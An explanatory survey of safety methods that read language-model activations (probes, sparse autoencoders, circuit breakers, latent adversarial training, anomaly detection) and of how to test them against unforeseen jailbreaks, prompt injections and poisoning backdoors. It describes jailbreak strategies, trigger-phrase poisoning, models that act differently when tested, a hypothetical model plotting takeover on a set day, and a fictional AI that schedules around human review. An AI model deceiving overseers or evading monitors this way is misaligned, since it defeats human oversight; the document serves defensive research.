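# Safety methods that use a model's internals to catch failures nobody specified

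## What it means to defend without naming the threat

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Companies train such models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons, and add further defences because the refusals sometimes fail. For most of these defences, developers list the attacks and misbehaviours they know of, then train the model or a separate filter against them. The designers of a smaller family of methods try to do without the list. They work with the numbers that a model computes on its way to an answer, and hope to detect or prevent failures, including ones that nobody described beforehand. Such methods are threat-agnostic, meaning that their designers can leave the attack, the bad behaviour, or both unspecified.

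### From text to activations

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta that researchers often use, each vector holds 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of 32 layers. Inside a layer, an attention step lets each token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect that "river" came before it. Another step transforms each vector on its own. The layer adds its results to the vector it received and passes the sum to the next layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

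Activations are the numbers that a network computes at its inner layers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a network as a learned algorithm that transforms its activations step by step until they yield an output. Developers design the training but almost never understand the algorithm it produces. Anyone who runs the model can record every activation, but these numbers, 4,096 per token and layer, come without labels. Researchers have two common tools for reading them.

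A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build a probe for harmful content, a researcher labels texts as harmful or harmless, runs the model on them, and stores the activations at some layer. The researcher then fits a simple formula that predicts the label from the activations. For a linear probe, the formula is a weighted sum, score = w·h + b, where h is the vector of activations, w is a vector of fitted weights, and b is a constant. The probe classifies a text as harmful if its score is above a chosen threshold. Sharkey and colleagues point out that because someone has to supply the labels, a probe can only find concepts that somebody was already looking for. They add that a probe measures correlation, so it can predict a property that plays no part in how the model produces its output.

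A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained without labels to reconstruct a model's activations through a very wide middle layer in which only a few units can be active at once. Each unit, called a feature, corresponds to one direction in the space of activations. The SAE thus turns 4,096 unlabelled activation values into a short list of active features from a dictionary that may hold millions. Many of these features have meanings that people recognise.

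The copy loses some information, however. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the copies from an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. An SAE's features also depend on the text used to train it. SAEs trained on general web text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had one. A detector that relies on an SAE could therefore miss a failure because the SAE has no feature for it.

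### Jailbreaks, backdoors and failures without an attacker

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, sorted jailbreaks by their rhetorical strategy. In many, the attacker asks the model to play a character who has no rules. In some, the attacker announces a "sudo mode", named after the command that grants administrator rights on a computer, and in a few, the attacker makes a moral case for breaking the guidelines. Other jailbreaks use no rhetoric. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes attackers who hide a request in program code or encode it in Base64, which turns it into a nonsensical-looking string of letters and digits. The GCG algorithm uses the model's gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the model likely to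 comply when attached to a request.

Current models vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In August 2026, the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak in its tests, while many universal jailbreaks worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. It credits the good results to more than a year of work on several layers of safeguards, which means they came from repeated improvement against known kinds of attack.

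A backdoor, which some papers call a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a particular phrase in the prompt. An attacker can plant one by adding documents to the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that contained a few documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it, but 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor, since a tester who does not know the trigger sees a model that works.

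Some failures happen without an attacker. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) lists "black swans", anomalies so rare that they escape detection, alongside jailbreaks and trojans. Models may also behave differently in testing than in use. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often tell the two apart, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

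### A filter for known attacks

The simplest threat-specific defence is a filter trained on known jailbreaks. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, for example, is a small classifier that labels a prompt benign or malicious before the main model processes it. Meta trained it on ordinary prompts and a large collection of known attacks, and says it is meant to detect "explicit, known attack patterns". This is useful because most attackers presumably reuse what has worked for others, but Meta warns in the model card that adversaries may develop attacks specifically to get past the classifier.

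How well such training carries over to attacks outside the collection depends on how much they differ from the attacks in it. Hawkins and colleagues trained a text classifier on jailbreaks and found that it missed 1.7% of those that belonged to known kinds. They then retrained it several times, leaving out a different kind each time. The classifier still caught every "sudo mode" prompt when that kind was left out, probably because closely related strategies remained in the training data, but it missed 8% of moral appeals, the kind least like the rest. The decline is small, but the test was undemanding. Hawkins and colleagues had labelled only ten moral appeals by hand and used another classifier for the remaining labels, and they excluded jailbreaks made of random-looking characters.

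Gaps are larger when the new attack works by a different mechanism. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a range of attacks on an ordinary Mistral 7B chat model and on R2D2, a Mistral model with extra training specifically against GCG. GCG succeeded in 88.7% of attempts on the ordinary model and 7.8% on R2D2. TAP-Transfer, which reuses prompts that a language model wrote against a different target, succeeded in 85.8% of attempts on the ordinary model and 68.7% on R2D2.

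### What the designer has to supply

Methods can be "threat-agnostic" to different degrees, and the easiest way to see the degree is to ask what the designer had to put into the method.

A defence against jailbreaks can be built from plainly harmful requests, without any examples of jailbreaks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which selects and rescales some of a model's attention components, rejected 96.44% of attacks on average when trained only on undisguised harmful prompts, and 96.58% when two families of jailbreak were added to the training data. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) presents a detector that uses benign and openly malicious prompts as reference points, but no jailbreaks. *AdaptiveGuard* reports that LlamaGuard, a filter that reads only text, blocked 72% of plain unsafe prompts and substantially fewer when the same prompts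 were disguised. The use of internals may explain the difference, but the attacks and models were not the same, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Circuit breakers go further because their designers need no prompts that attack the model. Zou and colleagues supplied harmful outputs, along with a "retain set" of ordinary text on which the model should not change, and trained the model's activations away from those that accompany the harmful outputs. They call the approach attack-agnostic because, they argue, a harmful answer involves the same internal states whichever attack produced it. The designers still have to specify the harm, though. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm and tested on another, protection depended largely on how close the two categories were. They also chose the training settings by checking results on a validation set of attacks, so the method did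 use some knowledge of attacks.

A probe is at about the same level. Its designer supplies examples of a concept, such as harmfulness or deception, and doesn't need to consider which attack might elicit that concept.

Untargeted latent adversarial training (LAT) also drops the harmful examples. The designer supplies ordinary task data, inputs paired with correct outputs, and doesn't specify what a failure looks like. During training, an optimiser disturbs the model's activations in whatever direction raises its error most, and the model has to learn to answer correctly anyway. Knowledge of specific attacks still influences this method too, because Casper and colleagues chose which layer to disturb by trying several and comparing both ordinary performance and robustness, and measuring robustness requires some attacks.

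Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) requires a trusted set of examples on which the model is known or assumed to work normally, and flags outputs that the model produced for unusual internal reasons. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) built test models that answer correctly when certain names appear in the prompt and follow a faulty rule when other names do. In their stricter setting, they fitted the detectors only to easy questions with names that trigger correct answers. They stress that MAD requires no assumption about how the odd behaviour arises, whereas backdoor detection usually assumes a rare codeword or pattern in the input. However, if the model already misbehaves on some of the trusted examples, the detector will treat that misbehaviour as normal.

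| Method | What the designer supplies | What can stay unspecified | Where knowledge of failures can still enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for known jailbreaks | Known jailbreaks and ordinary prompts | Only variants of the known attacks | The training data itself |
| Probe | Labelled examples with and without one concept | The attack | The choice of concept |
| Circuit breakers | Harmful outputs and ordinary text to preserve | The attack | Settings tuned on attack cases, as by Zou and colleagues |
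| Untargeted LAT | Ordinary task data | The attack and the bad behaviour | The layer, chosen partly by robustness, as by Casper and colleagues |
| MAD | A trusted set | The attack and the bad behaviour | Picking the best of several detectors by their test scores |

The rows are not ranked by quality. A detector built without any information about harm can only flag what is unusual, and unusual things are often harmless. So its false alarms matter as much as its catches, and a measure that hides them can make a weak detector look strong.

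### Three measures

Detectors usually give each case a number, the anomaly score, and the user decides how high is too high. AUROC measures how well the scores separate bad cases from good ones without fixing that threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case gets a higher score than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three attacks score 9, 7 and 4, and four ordinary prompts score 8, 3, 2 and 1. That makes twelve pairs of one attack and one ordinary prompt. The attack has the higher score in ten of them, all except the two that pair the 7 and the 4 with the 8, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

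A deployed detector needs a threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of bad cases the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag only a fixed share of good cases. Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 ordinary prompts and 100 attacks, with the threshold set to flag 10 of the ordinary prompts, or 1%. If 60 of the attacks score above that threshold, recall at a 1% false positive rate is 60%.

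A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks at a low false positive rate. For example, a detector might give its highest scores to 2% of ordinary prompts, rank all attacks just below them, and put the other 98% of ordinary prompts at the bottom. Its AUROC would be 0.98, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate would be zero, because the threshold would fall among the top-scoring ordinary prompts, above every attack. Something similar happened with the first version of Prompt Guard. On a private benchmark that Meta built from data outside the training set, it had an AUROC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of English-language attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The second version caught 97.5%, although its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.998.

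Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high. If a service receives a million ordinary prompts and a hundred attacks a day, a detector with the second version's figures would flag about 98 of the attacks, along with 10,000 ordinary prompts.

When a defence changes the model itself, there may be nothing to flag, so researchers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. If someone sends 200 harmful requests using the same jailbreak and receives 30 harmful answers, the rate is 15%. The figure depends on who decides what counts as a harmful answer (Zou and colleagues used a classifier and checked its labels by hand) and on how many tries the attacker gets. An attack that works 5% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

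A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without a second measure of how the model handles ordinary use. For backdoors, Souly and colleagues measured how often a trigger made a model switch from English to German. They also measured "clean accuracy", the share of outputs without the trigger in which the model stayed in English. For defences against jailbreaks, the second measure is usually the rate of needless refusals. The version of *AttentionSwitch* that saw only plain harmful prompts let 98.52% of benign prompts through, but its over-refusal rate, which its designers report separately, was 10.32%.

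## The argument for threat-agnostic methods and its premises

The idea of catching unknown attacks by looking for unusual activity comes from computer security. In 1987 Dorothy Denning proposed monitoring computers for abnormal use, reasoning that anyone who exploits a system's weaknesses has to use it abnormally. This was attractive because developers can't write a filter for a specific attack until that attack exists. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, reviewed the work that followed and listed nine assumptions behind it, among them that attacks are unusual, that unusual activity is malicious, and that attack-free training data is available. They doubted that the approach was viable on modern networks.

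The case for looking inside a model rests on similar assumptions, which one can write as five premises:

1. A failure involves internal processing that differs from normal processing.
2. The difference shows in something that people can measure.
3. Examples that people trust are enough to characterise normal processing.
4. A detector can tell harmful departures from harmless novelty.
5. All of this still holds when an attacker, or the training process, pushes against it.

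If all five premises are true, a detector can catch a failure that nobody described beforehand. Some such assumptions are unavoidable. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no backdoor detector can work universally without knowledge of the adversary, except when the data can take very few values. The paper concludes that detectors must build in such knowledge, explicitly or implicitly, though detection can still succeed in specific scenarios.

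### Differences inside the model (premises 1 and 2)

The basic reason to believe premise 1 is that a model that behaves differently must have computed something different. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), applies this to a model that only pretends to be honest. Throughout training, the model concludes that honesty serves its goals, so its answers vary only with its beliefs about the world. Once it is in use, it concludes that a lie would serve its goals better, and its answers start to vary with its strategy. The same parts of the network may be active in both cases, but the mechanism behind the answers has changed.

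However, a model can also do harm through its ordinary reasoning. If a nurse and a poisoner ask the same question about a drug, word for word, the model's activations are identical, and a detector given only this exchange can't distinguish the two.

The problem also arises for models with bad goals. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, considers a model that behaves well in order to gain power later. When it betrays its developers, it arguably does so for its usual reason, since it has always done whatever best served its long-term power. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC discussed a similar case, in which a model checks the date every day against a plan to take over on day 50. Filan doubted that anything anomalous happens on day 50, because the plan has been the same all along. Xu replied that the model behaved well in training only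 because the date check always gave the same result, so a detector should flag the first day on which the result changes. Xu acknowledged that the same rule could flag a model the first time it sees a new year.

Nate Soares's essay *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) argues that harmful plans can come from combinations of harmless habits. In his fictional example, developers have trained an AI to suppress deceptive thoughts. The AI finds that sending long instructions to a laboratory causes delays, which happen because people are reviewing the instructions. The AI can't think about the review directly, so it treats the delay as an ordinary obstacle. It translates the problem into the kind of abstract graph it uses for strategy games, then searches the graph and finds a schedule that avoids the delay and therefore the review. Each step is useful elsewhere, and suppressing the graph search could make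 the AI worse at strategy games.

Whether premise 1 is true therefore depends on how much detail we use to describe the model's processing. Two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in full detail almost every exchange is unique, but a description as coarse as "the model chose what served its goals" may fit them all. A detector needs an intermediate level of detail, at which failures look unusual compared with ordinary use.

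Premise 2 looks safer, because anything in the prompt that affects the output has to pass through the activations. It could still be false, because there may be different processes that no practical calculation can tell apart, even with every activation available. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with an old test for prime numbers. The test takes a number n and a random smaller number a, divides aⁿ by n, and checks whether the remainder is a. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all divide 560. Primes pass for a much simpler reason, but the test gives the same result for both.

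Mathematicians didn't find better tests until the 1970s, long after they knew the simple one. So people can understand a procedure completely and still lack a way to tell why it gave a particular result. ARC knew of no pair of mechanisms that clearly can't be distinguished, but it put the chance of a general result strong enough for its purposes at only about 20%.

Cryptography provides a more direct challenge. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) describes a 2022 proof that attackers can, in some cases, plant a backdoor that nobody can detect without breaking standard encryption. The proof concerns telling a backdoored model from a clean one. Detectors that run while the model is in use also see the input that triggers the backdoor, which ARC expects to make an attack far easier to recognise.

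### What counts as normal (premise 3)

Developers usually have many more examples of good behaviour than of any particular failure, and they can choose which ones to trust. The trusted set may not have to be perfect, since ARC's proposal allows bad cases as long as their total probability stays below a small limit. Xu suggested to Filan that researchers could start from a model with random weights, which is too incompetent to deceive anyone, and ask whether a later model gets good results for the same reasons.

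The main worry is that the trusted set already contains the failure. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) warned that an attacker could teach an anomaly detector to accept illegitimate activity as normal. Security researchers have tried to clean their data. Gates and Taylor describe one group that kept only patterns of network traffic found on three different days, which removes attacks only if they don't recur.

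Cleaning the set is harder still when a model hides its intentions, because the bad examples may look fine. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* argues that a set both diverse enough and clean enough is probably impossible to build, since such a model may already misbehave in small, invisible ways during training. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping only a narrow range of carefully checked examples, but then more of the model's ordinary work will look abnormal.

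Even with perfectly clean data, the designer of a detector must choose how to represent it. Many detectors estimate how densely normal examples cluster around each point and flag points where the density is low. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* shows that the result depends on the representation even if the density estimate is exact. For example, if the sides of a set of squares are spread evenly between 1 and 3 centimetres, all sizes are equally typical when measured by side length. The density by area, however, is the density by side length divided by twice the side length, so the largest squares have a third of the density of the smallest and look the most unusual. With activations, the designer has to choose a layer, a scale and perhaps a set of features before knowing what failure to expect.

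### Harmless novelty and false alarms (premise 4)

Models constantly encounter new names, events and tasks, nearly all of them harmless. Premise 4 rests on the hope that a model handles most of these with methods it already has. In the interview with Filan, Xu gives the example of a model that has learned to add. If the model adds larger numbers than it has ever seen in the same way as before, a detector that looks only at inputs might flag them, but one that tracks the method would have no reason to.

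Some harmless tasks do require new methods, though. ARC acknowledges that a system guarding a vault could look as suspicious when it stops a thief as when it tampers with the cameras, if nobody attempted a theft in the trusted examples. The former ARC researcher expects such false alarms to be constant, while others at ARC expected them only in more outlandish situations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* points out that this disagreement is hard to settle while nobody has a working algorithm. What counts as harmful also depends on the setting. Gates and Taylor note that a military site may treat any file-sharing between computers as malicious, while a university may consider it normal.

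The rarity of failures makes all this worse, because false alarms can swamp the real ones, as in the Prompt Guard example. Take a detector with 90% recall at the same 1% false positive rate, and 1,000,000 exchanges of which 100 are failures. It catches 90 failures and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 0.9% of its 10,089 alarms are real. The general formula is

P(failure | alarm) = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)),

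where b is the share of exchanges that are failures, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. Since b is only 0.0001 here, improving recall hardly helps: with perfect recall, just under 1% of alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 ordinary exchanges.

Axelsson made the same argument about computer intrusions. He assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them produced by intruders, and calculated that even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of around 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He also cited research on industrial plants suggesting that most operators have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false.

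One reply is that an alarm can trigger a cheap second check, perhaps by another model, with people reviewing only what remains. In the example, the detector reduces a million exchanges to about ten thousand, so the company can spend a hundred times as much on each for the same total cost. If the second check confirms 90% of the real failures and only 1% of the false alarms, 81 real failures and about 100 false alarms remain, so 45% of the remaining alarms are real. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and the improvement will be smaller if the second check misjudges the same exchanges as the detector.

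Reviewers can also put harmless mechanisms on an approved list so that they don't cause alarms again. Xu argued to Filan that if the world is stable and a million clean examples are available, the false alarm rate should be around one in a million, because anything more common would already be on the list. That seems too optimistic if there are many rare mechanisms. A model with a billion equally common ways of doing its job would use at most a million of them in those examples, leaving at least 99.9% off the list.

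A second check also takes time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before responding, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. For a chatbot, a short delay on one answer in a hundred is probably a minor drawback. ARC points to harder cases, where a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe or where nobody can judge the flagged behaviour properly.

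### Pressure from attackers and from training (premise 5)

A detector that catches failures that arise by chance may still miss failures that someone has selected to get past it. For example, almost every random number that passes the test for primes is prime. But ARC explains that someone who searches for a passing number with a further property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers may well find a Carmichael number. Similarly, an attacker who searches for prompts that produce harmful answers and low anomaly scores is searching for the detector's mistakes. Gates and Taylor cite work on how intruders can find a detector's blind spots and then change their attacks to exploit them.

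An attacker who uses a model through a chat window controls the text but can't set the activations directly, and Casper and colleagues note that some activation patterns can't arise from any real input. The attacker needs a pattern that both produces the harm and looks normal to the detector. How hard this is depends on whether the detector measures something that contributes to the harm. If it only measures something that usually accompanies harm, the attacker may be able to remove that signal and still cause the harm.

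Training can create the same pressure without any attacker. If developers train a model to keep its anomaly score low, the model could stop the bad processing or carry it out in a form that the detector misses, and training rewards both equally. Soares mentions in *Deep Deceptiveness* that training against the deceptive thoughts a tool detects may also train the model to evade the tool. Developers can avoid most of this pressure by never training on the detector's output. But ARC suggests responding to an alarm by shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case, which would bring some of the pressure back.

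### Detecting and preventing

A detector classifies individual exchanges without changing the model, while a preventive method changes how the system behaves so that the failure doesn't happen and nobody has to recognise it. Goldwasser and colleagues compare prevention to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some maximum like a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels out. Because the program receives only randomised inputs, an error at a particular x and y rarely matters, and repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes mistakes very unlikely. Nobody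 has to find the errors or look inside the program. The method does assume that one can work out the right answer for one input from the answers for other, random inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved related results for tasks whose true answers are close to linear, polynomial or certain other well-structured functions. Open-ended conversation has no known structure of this kind, so latent adversarial training and circuit breakers need different premises.

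Untargeted LAT does not require anyone to interpret the activations or tell harmful novelty from harmless novelty, so it needs neither premise 2 nor premise 4. But the optimiser's disturbances must resemble the effects of real failures on the activations closely enough that a model which resists the disturbances also resists the failures. In support of this assumption, Casper and colleagues argue that the space of possible inputs is enormous, while the activations hold a compressed version of the concepts the model uses, so it may be easier to find a failure by disturbing activations than by searching for the prompt that causes it. The optimiser can also reach states that no real input produces, which helps it go beyond known failures, but the model may then spend training on states that never occur. A form of premise 3 also remains, because the ordinary task data must contain the right answers.

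The main premise of circuit breakers, as already mentioned, is that the internal states behind a harmful output don't depend on the attack. If this holds, covering a well-defined set of outputs is enough. Zou and colleagues also argue that a model writes its answer in many steps and an attacker has to keep control throughout, so every step is a chance to interrupt the harm. The method also needs the states behind harmful outputs to be separate enough from those behind harmless ones that training can change the first without disrupting the second. Advice on treating a poisoning, for example, may draw on much of the same knowledge as advice on causing one. This requirement is close to premise 4, except that a mistake damages ordinary answers instead of raising a false alarm.

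Both preventive methods still depend on a version of premise 5, because an attacker may find another internal route to the same failure. Because they raise no alarms, the base-rate problem doesn't apply to them, but developers also get no warning when a failure gets past them.

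## How to test a defence on attacks it was not built for

Researchers can't test a method on failures nobody has thought of, so they leave some known failures out when building it and then check whether it handles them. The attacks, behaviours and data used to build or tune a method are its design set. The value of a test depends mostly on how much the test cases differ from that set.

### Five tests

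Suppose a company has gathered jailbreaks and ordinary prompts from several sources and wants to know how well a probe tells them apart. The easiest test is a random split, in which the company shuffles the prompts, trains the probe on most of them and tests it on the rest. A common variant, cross-validation, divides the data into, say, five parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other four. Passing shows that the probe has not merely memorised its examples, but it is little evidence that the probe will catch new attacks, because every kind of attack in the test also appears in training, often in almost the same words.

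To test on a withheld attack family, the company keeps one kind of attack, such as role-play, out of the design set and tests the probe on it. If the probe passes, it has picked up something that the withheld kind shares with the others. However, the withheld kind may closely resemble one used in training, and all the prompts may come from the same authors and templates. The ordinary prompts usually come from the same sources as before, so the test is a poor measure of how often the probe raises false alarms on unfamiliar traffic.

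Withholding a dataset means leaving everything from one source out of the design set, including any ordinary prompts. If the probe passes on the withheld dataset, it doesn't depend on the formatting, length or common topics of the datasets it was designed on. The withheld attacks can still be of the same kinds as those in the design set, since different datasets often overlap in this way.

A withheld-behaviour test checks a defence against a kind of misbehaviour it was not built to catch. The company might train a probe on requests for help with weapons and test it on conversations in which the model lies to the user. Among tests that use a fixed set of examples, this one comes closest to measuring what threat-agnostic methods are meant to do. A pass shows that the method responds to something broader than the harm its designers had in mind, although the next behaviour might still defeat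 it. Zou and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they trained circuit breakers on one category of harm and tested them on another.

The most severe test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and keeps changing the attack to get past it. A pass is stronger evidence when the attacker has more knowledge, skill and budget. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) distinguish between attackers who are unaware of a defence, those who know that one exists, and those who know its exact rule. They acknowledge that their experiments, which use a fixed set of attacks, directly test only the unaware kind. Surviving well-informed attackers with large budgets is the best available evidence that a defence will withstand deliberate misuse, but it covers only the goals those attackers pursued, and a cleverer attacker may still succeed.

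This order is approximate. A withheld attack family that resembles nothing in training can be a harder test than a withheld dataset of familiar attacks, so what the testers withheld matters more than the name of the test.

### Unforeseen attacks on image models

Researchers who study image classifiers ran into this problem before language models became widespread. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture of a dog by changing it so slightly that people barely notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate such pictures during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. In 2019, most researchers still tested these classifiers against the same attacks they had trained on. The most popular was the L∞ attack, which can change every pixel, but only up to a small fixed limit.

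Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, argued that real attackers don't limit themselves to the attacks developers expect. They gave the example of advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, consists of six attacks, four of which were new: artificial fog, artificial snow, striped visual noise, and changes to the compressed form of the image. They advised developers to use all six only for testing, since the benchmark would stop measuring resistance to unforeseen attacks if developers trained on them. A later version lists Kaufmann as first author, so the paper is also cited under that name.

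Attacks differ in strength, which makes raw accuracies hard to compare. Kang and colleagues therefore scored a classifier against each attack as

score = 100 × (sum of the classifier's accuracies at six attack strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack, at the same six strengths).

A score of 100 means the classifier performs as well against an attack as one trained on that attack. The overall score for unforeseen attacks is the average of the scores for the six attacks.

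A classifier without adversarial training had an overall score of 14.0. Training against a moderate L∞ attack raised it to 42.3, so preparing for one attack helped with others. But when Kang and colleagues trained against an L∞ attack four times as strong, the score on L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1 while the score on unforeseen attacks fell to 37.5. The best overall score from training on either of two standard attacks was 50.7, about half of what training on the unforeseen attacks would give.

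The strength of the attack also mattered. One classifier seemed to resist a warping attack it had not been trained on when the warping was mild, but not when it was stronger. A defence may therefore do well on a withheld attack only because the testers used a weak version of it.

### Withholding whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied the withheld-dataset test to probes that detect malicious prompts. It used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in material a model works on, such as an email, hoping the model will obey it. The harmless prompts included business emails and everyday questions.

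For each prompt, Fomin recorded Llama 3.1 8B's last-layer activations at the end of the user's message, then fitted a linear probe to them. Under cross-validation, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then trained the probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC over the pooled predictions was 0.912.

The same happened with other models. Cross-validation gave an AUROC above 0.99 for every model, and withholding datasets lowered it by 8.0 points for Gemma 3 27B, 8.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, 15.4 for Qwen 3.5 4B and 16.5 for Qwen 3.5 2B. Results on individual datasets were also unpredictable. With Llama, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in a dataset of injections aimed at models that use tools, but with the smallest Qwen model it caught none.

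Six of the datasets come with an official test portion, so it is possible to compare the probe's accuracy on new prompts from a familiar source with its accuracy on prompts from an unfamiliar one. The table shows the results for Llama, though the two columns use somewhat different samples of each dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | Rest of the dataset in training | Whole dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
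| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, 60% harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Business emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, 70% harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions, 63% harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% |

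The Enron row shows the false alarms that harmless novelty can cause. When the training data contained no Enron emails, the probe flagged 17.4% of them as malicious, although all were harmless.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.912 but missed many attacks at low false positive rates. When Fomin set the threshold so that the probe flagged 3% of harmless prompts, it caught 55.6% of jailbreaks, compared with 28.9% for the text filter LlamaGuard at the same rate. At 0.4%, the probe caught 20.4% of jailbreaks, while another text filter, Prompt Guard 2, caught 48.5%, so access to the model's internals did not guarantee better detection. The comparison with Prompt Guard 2 may favour the filter, because Meta's training data could overlap with the benchmark, whereas Fomin always tested the probe on a dataset outside its training data.

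One likely reason for the gap is that a probe can learn to recognise where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. If every training prompt laid out like an Enron email is harmless, the probe can classify those prompts correctly by layout alone. Fomin trained a separate classifier on sparse autoencoder features to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. But datasets with only one kind of prompt can't be the whole explanation, because on five datasets that contain both kinds, withholding the dataset from training still lowered accuracy by an average of 12.5 points.

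To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin fitted a probe to the SAE features and compared each feature's weight with and without each dataset in training. The retention of feature j is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j,

where w_j is its weight in the full probe and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is missing. A feature that signals attacks everywhere should have a retention near 1. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing. Fomin counted a feature as a dataset shortcut if its retention was at most 0.5, which applied to 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama and 44% on Gemma. These shares depend on the cutoff. On Llama, cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7 give anything from 14% to 56%.

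Removing all 14 shortcut features on Llama changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features could replace them. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and they are better seen as a symptom of training data in which a prompt's source and its harmfulness are closely linked.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, balancing the kinds of attack, and training the probe's inputs to hide which dataset they came from. They changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, far too little to close the gap. The largest loss came from removing the 16 directions in activation space that best revealed a prompt's dataset before fitting the probe. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of email injections but fell by 34.4 points on the injections against tool-using models. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions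 that reveal a prompt's origin therefore seem to overlap with those that reveal an attack, so one can't simply delete the unwanted information.

### When a withheld attack is a close relative

Studies that withhold some types of attack from training report anything from a collapse in performance to no drop. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) reports a large drop. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts, labelled them by the intent of the instruction they contained, and trained a small text classifier on them. The classifier scored 100% on a random split, but this test was easy because 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When Akhi withheld three types of attack, accuracy fell to 75.5%. Labelling every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0%.

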